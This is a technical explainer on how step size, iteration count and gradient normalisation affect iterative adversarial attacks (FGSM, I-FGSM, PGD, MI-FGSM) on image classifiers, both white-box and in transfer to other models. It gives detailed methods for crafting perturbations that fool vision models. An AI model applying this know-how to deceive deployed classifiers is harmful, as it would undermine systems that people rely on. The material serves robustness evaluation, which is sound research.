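# Fixed and adaptive step sizes in iterative adversarial attacks: success on the attacked model and on other models

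## How an iterative attack works and why its step size matters

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The altered image usually looks the same as the original to a person. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They ran an optimiser on the pixels of correctly classified images, and for every network and image they tried, it found a very similar image that the network misclassified.

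Most later attacks use the gradient of the model's loss. The loss measures how badly the model's output fits the true label, and its gradient gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss would change if that pixel changed a little. An iterative attack repeatedly computes the gradient and moves the image a short way in a direction that raises the loss. The length of each move is the step size. It affects how often the attack fools the model that supplied the gradients and how often the finished images fool other models. A step size that works well on the attacked model can work poorly on other models, and vice versa.

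### What the attacker may change

An attacker with no limits could simply replace the picture, so researchers fix a limit in advance. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the usual form: an altered image $x'$ counts only if its distance from the original $x$ is at most some small number $\epsilon$. For images the distance is commonly the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. An L-infinity limit of $\epsilon$ therefore means that no pixel value may move by more than $\epsilon$ up or down. This $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. (A colour image has three values per pixel, one each for red, green and blue, and "pixel" in this literature often means one of those values.)

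A common budget is 16 on the scale from 0 to 255, which is 16/255, or about 0.063, on the scale from 0 to 1. Papers use both scales, so readers need to know which one a paper uses to interpret its step size.

The budget limits how much each pixel can change but not how many pixels can change, so small changes can add up to a large effect on the model's output. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed this with a linear model in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If the model has weights $w$, a perturbation $\eta$ changes its output by $w^\top\eta$. The largest change within the budget comes from $\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which moves every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the output. The output then changes by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of pixel values. Even when $\epsilon$ is tiny,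 the effect grows with the size of the image, and a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 pixel values. In their test, a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s went from a 1.6% error rate to 99% at a budget of 0.25 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1).

The budget is a convenient simplification, since real attackers may crop or rotate an image. Carlini and colleagues call this kind of limit a poor match for real threats but still think it useful, because a model that fails under such a tight restriction will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom.

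### White-box attacks and transfer attacks

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can compute its gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes gradients only on one model, the surrogate, and then submits the resulting images to another, the victim. The standard measure for both is the attack success rate, which is the share of test images that the surrogate (for white-box success) or the victim (for transfer success) misclassifies after the attack.

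Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial images can transfer between networks, even networks trained on separate halves of the data. In one of their digit experiments, a second network with smaller layers misclassified 20.3% of the images built to fool one small network. Stronger random noise caused no errors in the second network. The usual explanation for transfer is that different models learn similar decision boundaries around the same image.

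Defenders run white-box attacks to estimate the worst case. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the quantity of interest as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(x+\delta,\,y)\Big],$$

the average, over images $x$ with true labels $y$, of the highest loss $J$ that any perturbation $\delta$ within the budget can cause. Random trials are hopeless for this. As Carlini and colleagues work out, a system that fails one time in a billion has less than a 0.1% chance of showing a failure in a million random tests, whereas an attack goes looking for the failure.

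But nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a network of useful size, so an attack only finds *some* perturbation with a high loss. Its success rate is therefore a lower bound on the model's weakness. A badly chosen step size lowers that bound and makes the model look more robust than it is.

Transfer is one way to mount a black-box attack, in which the attacker knows little or nothing about the system. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls black-box attacks the most practical kind. It says white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, but defends them as a way to test systems against worst-case adversaries.

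Transfer attacks are also useful to someone who cares only about the worst case, because they can reveal gradient masking. Some defences cause this fault, which leaves a model with gradients that don't help an attacker. A white-box attack then fails even though adversarial examples still exist, while images made on an ordinary surrogate model often fool the defended model. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise checking that transfer attacks succeed less often than the white-box attack, since the opposite result suggests that the white-box attack is broken.

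The choice of attacker can greatly change the measured robustness. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on adversarial versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and attacked it at a budget of 8 out of 255. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 50.0% under a white-box attack of seven steps, and 45.8% under one of twenty steps. Images made by running the seven-step attack on a separately trained copy lowered accuracy to 64.2%, and images made on a copy trained only on clean photographs lowered it to 86.0%. Someone who had run just that last attack might have thought the network nearly immune. Robustness to one transfer attack is thus weak evidence of robustness in general. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) gives this warning because transfer depends strongly on how similar the two models are.

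### The updates

Four attacks are standard in this literature. Below, $x$ is the clean image, $y$ its true label, $J$ the loss and $\nabla_x J$ its gradient with respect to the pixels. The function $\mathrm{sign}$ replaces each entry of the gradient with $+1$, $-1$ or $0$.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues derived from their linear argument, takes one step as long as the whole budget:

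$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big).$$

This is exactly the most damaging perturbation for a linear classifier such as logistic regression, but for a deep network it is a guess based on the slope at the starting point.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, applied the same step repeatedly at a shorter length $\alpha$, with a fresh gradient each time. Most papers call the result I-FGSM, for iterative FGSM:

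$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_t,y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $t$ counts the iterations, $x_t$ is the image after $t$ of them, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The symbol $\Pi$ stands for projection, which clips every pixel after the step so that it stays within the budget and within the valid range. For a pixel with original value $X$ and new value $X'$ on the scale from 0 to 255, the projected value is

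$$\min\{255,\; X+\epsilon,\; \max\{0,\; X-\epsilon,\; X'\}\}.$$

With a budget of 16, a pixel that starts at 250 can therefore end anywhere from 234 to 255, and one that starts at 100 can end anywhere from 84 to 116. With a single iteration and $\alpha=\epsilon$, I-FGSM is the same as FGSM with its output clipped to the valid range.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), as Mądry and colleagues used it, has the same update, with the step size in the same place, but starts from a random point inside the budget instead of $x_0 = x$. An attacker can restart it from several such points and keep the best result. Carlini and colleagues consider the two attacks nearly identical apart from the random start and see little use in running both.

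The momentum iterative method, MI-FGSM, changes the direction of the step. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, keep a running sum $g_t$ of past gradients, starting from $g_0 = 0$, and take the sign of that:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t,y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t,y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big).$$

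The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of the accumulated gradient carries over to the next iteration. Dong and colleagues used 1.0, which keeps all of it, and setting $\mu = 0$ reduces the method to I-FGSM. The denominator is the gradient's L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. They divide by it because the gradient's size varies between iterations, and an iteration with a large gradient would otherwise dominate the sum. The division doesn't affect how far the image moves, because after the sign is taken, each pixel moves by $\alpha$ whatever the size of $g_{t+1}$.

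In all these attacks, the gradient decides only the direction in which each pixel moves. The attacker sets the distance through $\alpha$ ($\epsilon$ for FGSM), except where the gradient is exactly zero or projection cuts the move short. Mądry and colleagues said they used the sign because this makes the step size simpler to choose.

### The default step size

The commonest choice is

$$\alpha = \epsilon/T,$$

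where $T$ is the number of iterations. Its attraction is bookkeeping. $T$ steps of $\epsilon/T$ add up to exactly $\epsilon$, so an attack that starts from the clean image cannot leave the budget, and projection has nothing left to do except keep pixel values valid. The algorithm of Dong and colleagues sets the step size this way. It is still the convention: the benchmark of Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, uses a budget of 16/255, ten iterations and a step size of 1.6/255 for its untargeted attacks, those that aim at any wrong class.

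The first iterative attack did not follow this rule. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by 1 out of 255 per iteration and ran $\min(\epsilon+4,\ 1.25\,\epsilon)$ iterations. They chose this number by rule of thumb so that a pixel could reach the edge of the budget while keeping the computation manageable. At a budget of 16 that makes 20 steps, so a pixel can take two steps in the wrong direction and still finish at the edge.

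The default has no slack at all. If $k$ of a pixel's $T$ steps go against the rest, and the valid range does not interfere, the pixel finishes at a distance of

$$\epsilon\left(1-\frac{2k}{T}\right)$$

from where it began. With ten steps of 1.6, one reversal leaves it at 12.8 and three leave it at 6.4. Only a pixel whose gradient keeps the same sign in all ten iterations uses its full allowance of 16. FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full 16. So the two attacks can have the same budget on paper and alter the image by quite different amounts.

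PGD's steps usually add up to more than the budget. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network against seven steps of 2 with a budget of 8, for a total of 14, and their strongest test of it used twenty such steps, for a total of 40. An attack that starts at a random point needs the extra distance because a pixel that starts at one edge of its allowed range has to move 16 to reach the other.

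Under the default, raising $T$ also shrinks $\alpha$, so a graph of success against the number of iterations cannot show which of the two caused a change in success.

### Two pixels, two directions

In a two-pixel image whose loss has the gradient $(0.8,\ 0.1)$, a small change to the first pixel affects the loss eight times as much as the same change to the second. With $\alpha = 1.6$, the sign update moves the image by $(1.6,\ 1.6)$, so both pixels change equally. Multiplying the gradient by a scaling factor $\gamma = 2$ instead moves the image by $(1.6,\ 0.2)$, which preserves the eight-to-one ratio.

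Both updates change the first pixel by the same amount, but their directions differ by about 38 degrees. The sign update is 45 degrees from the first pixel's axis, and the raw gradient update is about 7 degrees from it.

Which update is better depends on how the size of the perturbation is measured. The loss rises by approximately the gradient times the movement, summed over the pixels, which is $0.8 \times 1.6 + 0.1 \times 1.6 = 1.44$ for the sign update and $0.8 \times 1.6 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 1.30$ for the raw gradient. If the only rule is that no pixel may move by more than 1.6, the sign update is better, as follows from the linear argument. But the sign update moved a straight-line distance of 2.26, against 1.61 for the raw gradient, and the raw gradient gained more loss per unit of distance (0.81 against 0.64). The sign update moved the second pixel 1.4 units further and gained only 0.14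 of loss from it. Whether this extra movement helps or hurts on a real network has to be tested by experiment.

Now suppose the gradient is ten times smaller, $(0.08,\ 0.01)$. The sign update is still $(1.6,\ 1.6)$, but the raw gradient times 2 shrinks to $(0.16,\ 0.02)$. A step size is a distance in pixel units, whereas the distance produced by a scaling factor $\gamma$ depends on the gradient it multiplies. A value of $\gamma$ that suits one image or iteration may therefore be far too small for the next.

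### The trade-off as first reported

Iterating makes an attack much stronger on the surrogate, but the first large tests suggested that it also makes the images less likely to fool other models. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked Inception v3, a classifier for the thousand-class ImageNet photographs, at a budget of 16, and tested the images on a second Inception v3 trained from a different random start. Among the images that fooled the first network, 56% of those from FGSM also fooled the second, compared with 46% of those from the iterative method. The figure was 13% for an iterative variant that pushes the image towards the class the model ranks least likely, although this variant fooled the first network almost every time. They wrote that there "might be an inverse relationship" between transfer and the ability to fool the surrogate,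 and guessed that iterative attacks overfit to the parameters of one network, but did not study this further.

Those percentages exclude images that failed to fool the surrogate. When Kurakin and colleagues counted errors over all the images, the second network's error rate was about the same under FGSM (52%) and the ordinary iterative attack (51%), but only 32% under the least-likely-class variant. So the original evidence for the trade-off was strong for the least-likely-class variant but, by this measure, which most papers now use, weak for the ordinary iterative attack.

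Dong and colleagues reported a clearer gap a year later, again at a budget of 16, with ten iterations for I-FGSM. Iterating raised the success rate on the surrogate, Inception v3, from 72.3% with FGSM to 100.0%, but lowered transfer success on Inception v4 from 28.2% to 22.8%. They argued that one long step underfits because the loss does not stay linear over that distance, while many short greedy steps move the image into a small region that only the surrogate misclassifies. Adding momentum raised transfer success to 48.8% with no loss on the surrogate, so a strong white-box attack need not transfer poorly, whatever causes the trade-off.

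The pattern has outlived the models of that time. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, with ResNet-50 as surrogate and VGG-16 as victim, FGSM has success rates of 49.2% and 54.6%, and I-FGSM 99.6% and 36.5%. (FGSM does better on the victim than on the surrogate here, which looks like a symptom of gradient masking but may only mean that one step is a weak attack on the surrogate.)

These comparisons test step size as much as iteration, because FGSM takes one step of 16 while I-FGSM by default takes ten steps of 1.6. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, later varied the two separately and disputed the overfitting account.

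### Where a rule can adapt

The step size $\alpha$ can vary across iterations, pixels and images. If we write $\alpha_{t,i}(x)$ for the distance that pixel $i$ of image $x$ moves at iteration $t$, we can classify step-size rules by which of $t$, $i$ and $x$ this distance depends on.

A fixed rule uses the same step size for every image, iteration and pixel, usually $\epsilon/T$. Other rules scale the step by a different factor for each image, perhaps because gradients are much larger on some images than on others. A rule can also vary the step by iteration, for example by taking long steps early and short ones late. It is a schedule if it sets these step sizes before the attack starts, and adaptive if it computes each one from the loss or the gradients during the attack. The step can also differ between pixels, so that a pixel with a large gradient changes more than its neighbour, as in the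 raw-gradient step of the two-pixel example.

Attacks often vary the step size in more than one way. The staircase sign method, one of the attacks that Wang and colleagues tested, multiplies the sign of each gradient entry by a weight that depends on the entry's size. The weights differ between pixels, and they also change with the image and the iteration because the method recomputes them from the current gradient.

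## Expressing different step-size rules in the same units

A step size of 1.6 and a scaling factor of 0.4 are both published settings for a ten-step attack with a budget of 16. The step size is already a distance, but the distance the scaling factor produces depends on the gradient, how the attacker normalises it, and the pixel scale. The scaling factor must therefore be converted into a distance before the two attacks can be compared.

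### One update for all the rules

The attacks described so far, and most of their adaptive relatives, fit one formula:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha_t\, D_t\, d_t\big).$$

The direction $d_t$ is usually the current gradient, written $g$, or the running sum of gradients that momentum attacks keep, written $m$. The number $\alpha_t$ applies to the whole image at iteration $t$. The diagonal matrix $D_t$ holds one multiplier per pixel, so before projection pixel $i$ moves by $\alpha_t D_{t,i}\, d_{t,i}$. AdaGrad, in the last row below, is a general-purpose optimiser that divides each entry of the gradient by a measure of that entry's past size.

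| Rule | $\alpha_t$ | $D_{t,i}$ | $d_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign update (I-FGSM, PGD) | $\alpha$ | $1/\lvert g_i\rvert$ | $g$ |
| MI-FGSM | $\alpha$ | $1/\lvert m_i\rvert$ | $m$ |
| Raw gradient | $\gamma$ | 1 | $g$ |
| Normalised gradient | $\gamma$ | $1/\lVert g\rVert$ for every pixel | $g$ |
| Scheduled sign update | for example $\alpha/\sqrt{t}$ | $1/\lvert g_i\rvert$ | $g$ |
| AdaGrad | $\alpha/\sqrt{t}$ | 1 / root mean square of pixel $i$'s gradients so far | $g$ |

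The split between $\alpha_t$ and $D_t$ is partly arbitrary. *Adapting Step-size* (Tao, Bao and colleagues, 2023) starts from AdaGrad with its decaying $\alpha/\sqrt{t}$ and replaces the average of past squared gradients with $g_i^2/t$. The multiplier for pixel $i$ then becomes $\sqrt{t}/|g_i|$, which cancels the $\sqrt{t}$ in the schedule and leaves ordinary I-FGSM with a constant step. The same attack can therefore be written with or without a schedule, and only the product $\alpha_t D_{t,i}\, d_{t,i}$ affects the image.

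AdaGrad's first step is also a sign update, if we ignore the small constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero, because the root mean square of a pixel's gradients after one iteration is $|g_i|$. The two rules differ only from the second iteration on.

The default step $\epsilon/T$ keeps the image within the budget without projection. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* that a rule with different steps for different pixels doesn't guarantee this and so needs the projection. Optimisation papers often define this projection with a distance weighted by $D_t$. It is the same as clipping whatever the weights, because the limits on one pixel don't depend on any other pixel. Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, print a version that multiplies the image by $D_t^{-1/2}$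 before clipping. Taken literally, this would rescale the pixel values, so implementations should use plain clipping.

### The sign update as a gradient step

The entry $1/|g_i|$ in the table comes from the fact that $\mathrm{sign}(a) = a/|a|$ for any nonzero $a$. Substituting this into the I-FGSM update gives, for each pixel whose gradient isn't zero,

$$x_{t+1,i} = \Pi\Big(x_{t,i} + \frac{\alpha}{|g_i|}\; g_i\Big).$$

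A sign update is therefore a gradient step with a multiplier of $\alpha/|g_i|$. In the two-pixel image with gradient $(0.8,\ 0.1)$, a step of 1.6 multiplies the first gradient entry by 2 and the second by 16. If the gradient shrinks tenfold, the multipliers grow to 20 and 160. So a fixed step size is a constant distance, but the equivalent multiplier changes with the gradient.

The multiplier grows when the gradient shrinks, as happens near a peak of the loss. Suppose the loss for a single pixel peaks when the pixel has risen by 4, and the gradient equals the remaining distance to the peak. A sign update with $\alpha = 1.6$ takes the pixel to 1.6, 3.2 and 4.8, after which it alternates between 3.2 and 4.8 for as long as the attack runs. A constant multiplier of 0.4 also takes the pixel to 1.6 first, but then to 2.56 and 3.14, and it reaches 3.98 after ten iterations.

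Standard convergence proofs for gradient methods use multipliers that decrease over time. In the 2026 paper, Tao and colleagues plotted the multiplier of one randomly chosen pixel and found no steady decrease under either I-FGSM or MI-FGSM. They argue that this is one reason transfer success dropped when they ran sign attacks for more iterations.

The algebra is correct, but the explanation of the drop is less certain. Their convergence theorem assumes that the loss is concave within the budget, meaning that it has no separate peaks, and they justify this only by saying that the region is small. The theorem also concerns the surrogate's loss, while transfer depends on the victim's. An attack that converges to the surrogate's peak may or may not fool the victim more often than one that keeps moving around near it.

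### Total step length

For a sign update, the total step length is the sum of the step sizes divided by the budget:

$$L = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\sum_{t} \alpha_t .$$

Other rules move different pixels by different distances, so the corresponding quantity is the average over pixels of $\frac{1}{\epsilon}\sum_t \alpha_t D_{t,i}|d_{t,i}|$. Both quantities measure distance before projection. The values for some common settings, given on the scale from 0 to 255, are as follows.

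| Attack | Budget | Steps | Total step length |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 16 | 1 of 16 | 1 |
| I-FGSM or MI-FGSM with the default step | 16 | 10 of 1.6 | 1 |
| Kurakin and colleagues' first iterative attack | 16 | 20 of 1 | 1.25 |
| Mądry and colleagues' PGD, in training | 8 | 7 of 2 | 1.75 |
| Mądry and colleagues' PGD, strongest test | 8 | 20 of 2 | 5 |

At a total of 1, starting from the clean image, the finished perturbation has a simple form. Apart from clipping at black and white, it is

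$$x_T - x = \epsilon \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathrm{sign}(g_t),$$

with $g_t$ the gradient at iteration $t$, so each pixel ends at the budget times the average of its gradient signs. With three of ten steps reversed, that is the 6.4 calculated earlier, whichever three they are.

With a larger total, the order of the steps matters because projection discards some of the movement. Ten steps of 4 with a budget of 16 give a total of 2.5. Suppose a pixel takes seven of those steps up and three down. If the downward steps come first, the pixel drops to $-12$ and then climbs to 16. If they come last, it reaches 16 after four steps, projection holds it there for the next three, and it then falls to 4. Late gradients therefore count for more than early ones. A total below 2 also limits an attack with a random start. In Mądry and colleagues' training attack, a pixel that started at $-8$ could get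 no higher than 6.

Reversals are common in practice. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Gradient Relevance Attack* (Zhu, 2023) reports that the signs of pixel perturbations fluctuate during an attack, so many steps cancel. Published perturbation sizes allow a rough estimate of how many. *Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports an average change of 10.3 per pixel for TIM, a momentum attack that blurs the gradient before using it, after ten iterations at a budget of 16. If the step was the default 1.6, the average pixel took at most 1.8 of its ten steps in the opposite direction to the rest. This is an upper bound because clipping at black and white also reduces the average change. TIM uses the sign of a running sum of gradients, which should flip less often than the sign of a fresh gradient, so plain I-FGSM probably loses more steps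 to reversals.

A step-size schedule can have the same total as a fixed step size and still produce a different image. If ten steps proportional to $1/\sqrt{t}$ add up to 16, the first is 3.19 and the last is 1.01. A pixel that moves in one direction on the first three steps and in the opposite direction on the other seven then ends 1.4 from its starting value. If the three opposing steps come last instead, it ends 9.6 away. With a fixed step of 1.6, it ends 6.4 away in both cases.

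The total also explains why the default, as Tao and colleagues mention in their 2025 paper, inconveniently requires the attacker to choose $T$ before starting. Stopping a ten-step attack after five iterations gives a total of 0.5, with no pixel more than 8 from its original value, whereas a five-step attack with its default step of 3.2 has a total of 1. Plotting success at each iteration of one long run is therefore a different experiment from plotting success against $T$.

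### Why a scaling factor needs its normalisation

Without the sign, the size of the direction vector matters, and so does the choice of norm. Yuan and colleagues proposed a method called APAA, which replaces the sign with a scaling factor. Its momentum version keeps the running sum of MI-FGSM, including the division of each gradient by its L1 norm, and changes only the step:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \gamma\, m_{t+1}\big).$$

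They set $\gamma$ to 0.4 for TIM and several other attacks on ImageNet, with pixel values from 0 to 255. Dividing the gradient by its $L_1$ norm gives its entries an average absolute value of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of entries. For a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, the first step therefore changes each pixel value by an average of $0.4/268{,}203$, or about 0.0000015.

Momentum can't make up the difference. With $\mu = 1$ and ten identical gradients, the second step is twice the first, the third is three times the first, and so on up to ten times. The total change is then 55 times the first step, or 0.00008. Yuan and colleagues measured an average change of 8.887 for TIM with their factor, about 100,000 times as much, so the printed formula and factor can't both describe the attack they ran.

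The likely explanation is that the code divides by the mean absolute value of the gradient instead of the sum. Torchattacks, a library of attacks for PyTorch, does this in its version of MI-FGSM, although the formula of Dong and colleagues uses the L1 norm. Other released code for momentum attacks does the same. The substitution has no effect on a sign attack, because it multiplies every gradient, and hence the running sum, by the same number $n$, which leaves the sign unchanged. If someone removes the sign and keeps the rest of the update, each step becomes $n$ times as large.

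Dividing by the mean absolute value makes the average first step exactly 0.4. If ten successive gradients agree, the average step then rises in increments of 0.4 to 4.0, giving a sum of 22 and a total step length of about 1.4. With some cancellation and clipping, an average final change of 8.887 is plausible. This normalisation is inferred from the arithmetic and from related code, whereas Yuan and colleagues print the L1 norm.

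How much the choice matters is easiest to see for one image size. For a 299 by 299 colour image, the same factor of 0.4 gives:

| Divide the gradient by | Average first step at $\gamma = 0.4$ | $\gamma$ for an average first step of 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | depends on the image and the model | no single value |
| L1 norm (sum of absolute values) | 0.0000015 | about 429,000 |
| L2 norm (square root of the sum of squares) | at most 0.0008 | at least 829 |
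| Largest absolute value | at most 0.4 | at least 1.6 |
| Mean absolute value | 0.4 | 1.6 |

With the L1 norm, the step also depends on the size of the image. CIFAR-10 images have only 3,072 entries, so the same factor moves their pixels 87 times as far per step as those of ImageNet images. Yuan and colleagues used a factor of 8 on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8. Division by the mean absolute value, the reading that works for ImageNet, doesn't fit this factor. The first step would average 8, the entire budget, and later steps could be longer still. Most pixels should then end at or near the edge of the budget, but the average change they report for MI-FGSM with their factor is 5.4. The L1 norm with pixels from 0 to 1 would fit better, since the average first step would be $8/3{,}072 = 0.0026$, or 0.66 on the scale from 0 to 255. This too is an inference, but if it is right, the 0.4 and the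 8 are in different units, so the CIFAR-10 factor can't be called twenty times larger.

The same problem affects MDCS, from Tao and colleagues' 2026 paper, which gives each pixel a multiplier that can only fall. The printed algorithm starts every multiplier at 1 and lowers it to $1/|m_i|$ once $|m_i|$ exceeds 1. But it also divides each gradient by its L1 norm, so after ten iterations the absolute values in $m$ add up to no more than 10, and fewer than ten pixels could exceed 1. For practically every pixel the multiplier would stay at 1, and the image would hardly change. If each gradient is instead divided by its mean absolute value, the entries of $m$ average 1 in absolute value at the first iteration, and the rule immediately lowers the multipliers of pixels above that average. The experiments again presumably used something other than the printed norm. Someone who implemented either method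 from the formulas alone would get an attack that does almost nothing, and might blame the step-size rule.

Normalisation also changes how the step size varies over time under a fixed factor. Yuan and colleagues describe their method as taking large steps early and smaller ones near the peak of the loss. That can happen with a raw gradient, which shrinks as the loss flattens. But after normalisation, a small gradient adds as much to the running sum as a large one. With $\mu = 1$, the steps then get longer for as long as the gradients point in similar directions, so a constant factor acts more like a rising schedule.

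### Converting between pixel scales

Dividing by 255 converts the step size of a sign update from the 0–255 scale to the 0–1 scale, as it does for the budget, so a step of 1.6 becomes $1.6/255$, or 0.0063. It also converts a scaling factor on a normalised gradient, because normalisation removes the gradient's own units.

A factor on a raw gradient needs a different conversion. If $u = 255\,v$, with $u$ on the larger scale and $v$ on the smaller, then the gradient with respect to $u$ is $1/255$ of the gradient with respect to $v$. The step on the larger scale has to be 255 times as long and starts from a gradient 255 times as small, so

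$$\gamma_u = 255^2\,\gamma_v = 65{,}025\,\gamma_v .$$

An attacker who converts a raw-gradient factor like a step size is therefore off by a factor of 255.

Code for the Inception networks often uses a third scale, from $-1$ to 1, twice as wide as the scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 16 becomes $32/255$, or 0.125, and a step of 1.6 becomes $3.2/255$. Entering $16/255$ on this scale halves the intended budget to 8.

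Library defaults can cause a less noticeable error. Torchattacks takes pixels from 0 to 1, and its MI-FGSM defaults are a budget of $8/255$ and ten steps of $2/255$, so the total step length is 2.5 times the budget. Changing only the budget to $16/255$ lowers this ratio to 1.25, and changing it to $4/255$ raises the ratio to 5. A plot of success against the budget that leaves the other defaults unchanged therefore varies both the budget and this ratio.

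### Measuring the steps and the finished perturbation

Five numbers make it possible to compare any two step-size rules. The first two describe the steps before projection, and the other three describe the finished perturbation $\delta = x_T - x$. All five should be on the same pixel scale.

| Quantity | How to compute it | FGSM at a budget of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| First step | average over pixels of $\alpha_1 D_{1,i}\lvert d_{1,i}\rvert$ | 16 |
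| Total step length | average distance over all iterations, divided by $\epsilon$ | 1 |
| Share of pixels at the budget | share with $\lvert\delta_i\rvert = \epsilon$ | nearly all |
| Mean absolute change | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lvert\delta_i\rvert$ | just under 16 |
| Root-mean-square change | $\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \delta_i^2}$ | just under 16 |

The FGSM values fall slightly short because some pixels start near black or white. Pixels stuck at the edge of the valid range are worth counting separately from those at the budget. Saving an image to a file also rounds its values, so a tolerance of half a grey level avoids missing pixels. For an attack that starts from the clean image and uses the default step, the share of pixels at the budget is the share whose steps never changed sign. This no longer holds if the steps add up to more than the budget.

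The mean absolute and root-mean-square changes differ when some pixels change much more than others. If every pixel changes by 8, both are 8. If half the pixels change by 16 and the rest don't change, the mean absolute change is still 8, but the root-mean-square change is 11.3.

Tao and colleagues used seven measures in the 2026 paper, including several meant to reflect what people notice. Because the measures did not all change together as the scaling factor grew, the researchers recommended using a range of them. Some of the seven overlap. The peak signal-to-noise ratio is the root-mean-square change on a logarithmic scale, $20\log_{10}(255/\mathrm{RMS})$, and the average L2 distance is closely related to it.

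When Yuan and colleagues replaced the sign in TIM with a scaling factor in their ImageNet attacks, the mean absolute change fell by about 14%, from 10.302 to 8.887, and the root-mean-square change fell from 11.108 to 9.693. The ratio of the root-mean-square change to the mean absolute change barely moved, from 1.08 to 1.09. For changes that follow a bell curve, it would be 1.25. The version without the sign therefore spread its changes almost as evenly over the pixels as the sign version did, probably because projection cut many of the largest changes back to 16.

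## Choosing a fixed step size and the number of iterations

With a fixed step size, an attacker must choose both its value $\alpha$ and the number of iterations $T$. For a sign update, the total step length is $L = \alpha T/\epsilon$, so changing $\alpha$ or $T$ alone changes how far the pixels can move.

Some researchers raise $T$ with $\alpha$ fixed, and some raise $\alpha$ with $T$ fixed, both of which increase $L$. Others use the default $\alpha = \epsilon/T$, which keeps $L$ at 1. More iterations can help in one of these experiments and hurt in another, and much of the disagreement about iterative attacks comes from treating the experiments as equivalent.

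### A fall from 37.1% to 15.5%

Tao and colleagues (2026) report that extra iterations can reduce transfer. They attacked ResNet-50 using I-FGSM with a budget of 16 on images from a 2017 adversarial-attack competition, then tested the resulting images on Inception v3. Transfer success peaked at 37.1% with two iterations and fell to 15.5% with twenty. They call this overfitting and attribute it to steps that don't shrink.

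The meaning of the fall depends on whether the steps also became shorter as $T$ rose, which they almost certainly did. The paper defines I-FGSM with $\alpha = \epsilon/T$, which gives two steps of 8 at one end of the curve and twenty steps of 0.8 at the other. Its main results, for ten steps of 1.6, include a success rate of 18.5% for the same two models, which is between the rates at the two ends. A constant step of 1.6 would make the peak very hard to explain. After two iterations no pixel could have moved by more than 3.2, a fifth of the budget, yet these images would have to transfer twice as well as the finished ones.

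The attack at the lowest point of the curve therefore used ten times as many gradients as the attack at the highest point, and its steps were a tenth as long. Either difference could have caused the drop.

### What the two explanations predict

According to the overfitting explanation, the surrogate's loss depends both on patterns that other models have also learned and on quirks of the surrogate. The more gradients an attack uses, the more closely the image fits those quirks. If this is right, raising $T$ at a constant $\alpha$ should eventually lower transfer success, even while the loss on the surrogate keeps rising. Making the gradients less specific to one model, for example by randomly changing the image before computing each gradient, should delay this drop.

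The other explanation is that short steps move the image too little. If so, raising $T$ at a constant $\alpha$ should improve transfer until the perturbation has roughly filled the budget, after which success should level off. Raising $\alpha$ at a constant $T$ should also help.

Both explanations predict a fall under the default rule, the second because reversals cancel more of a pixel's movement when the steps are short and numerous. If a pixel's gradient sign is as random as a coin toss at each iteration, the pixel finishes an average of 8 from its original value after two steps of 8, but only 3.9 after ten steps of 1.6 and 2.8 after twenty steps of 0.8. The curve from Tao and colleagues therefore isn't enough to distinguish between the explanations, which requires experiments that fix either the step size or the number of iterations and vary the other.

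### Changing one number at a time

Zhang and colleagues ran such an experiment with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a budget of 16 and 1,000 images from the same competition. At a fixed step size, transfer improved with more iterations and then levelled off. Larger steps also improved transfer when the number of iterations was fixed, especially when it was small. With enough iterations, I-FGSM transferred better than FGSM. The results were similar when they added momentum, random image resizing or gradient smoothing.

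They conclude that the weak transfer of I-FGSM comes from "its small T rather than its large T". A small $\alpha$ also weakened transfer in their tests, so the cause seems to be too little total movement. Twenty steps of size 1 lowered the true class to an average rank of about 15th out of 1,000 on the victim models, while twenty steps of size 4 lowered it to about 40th.

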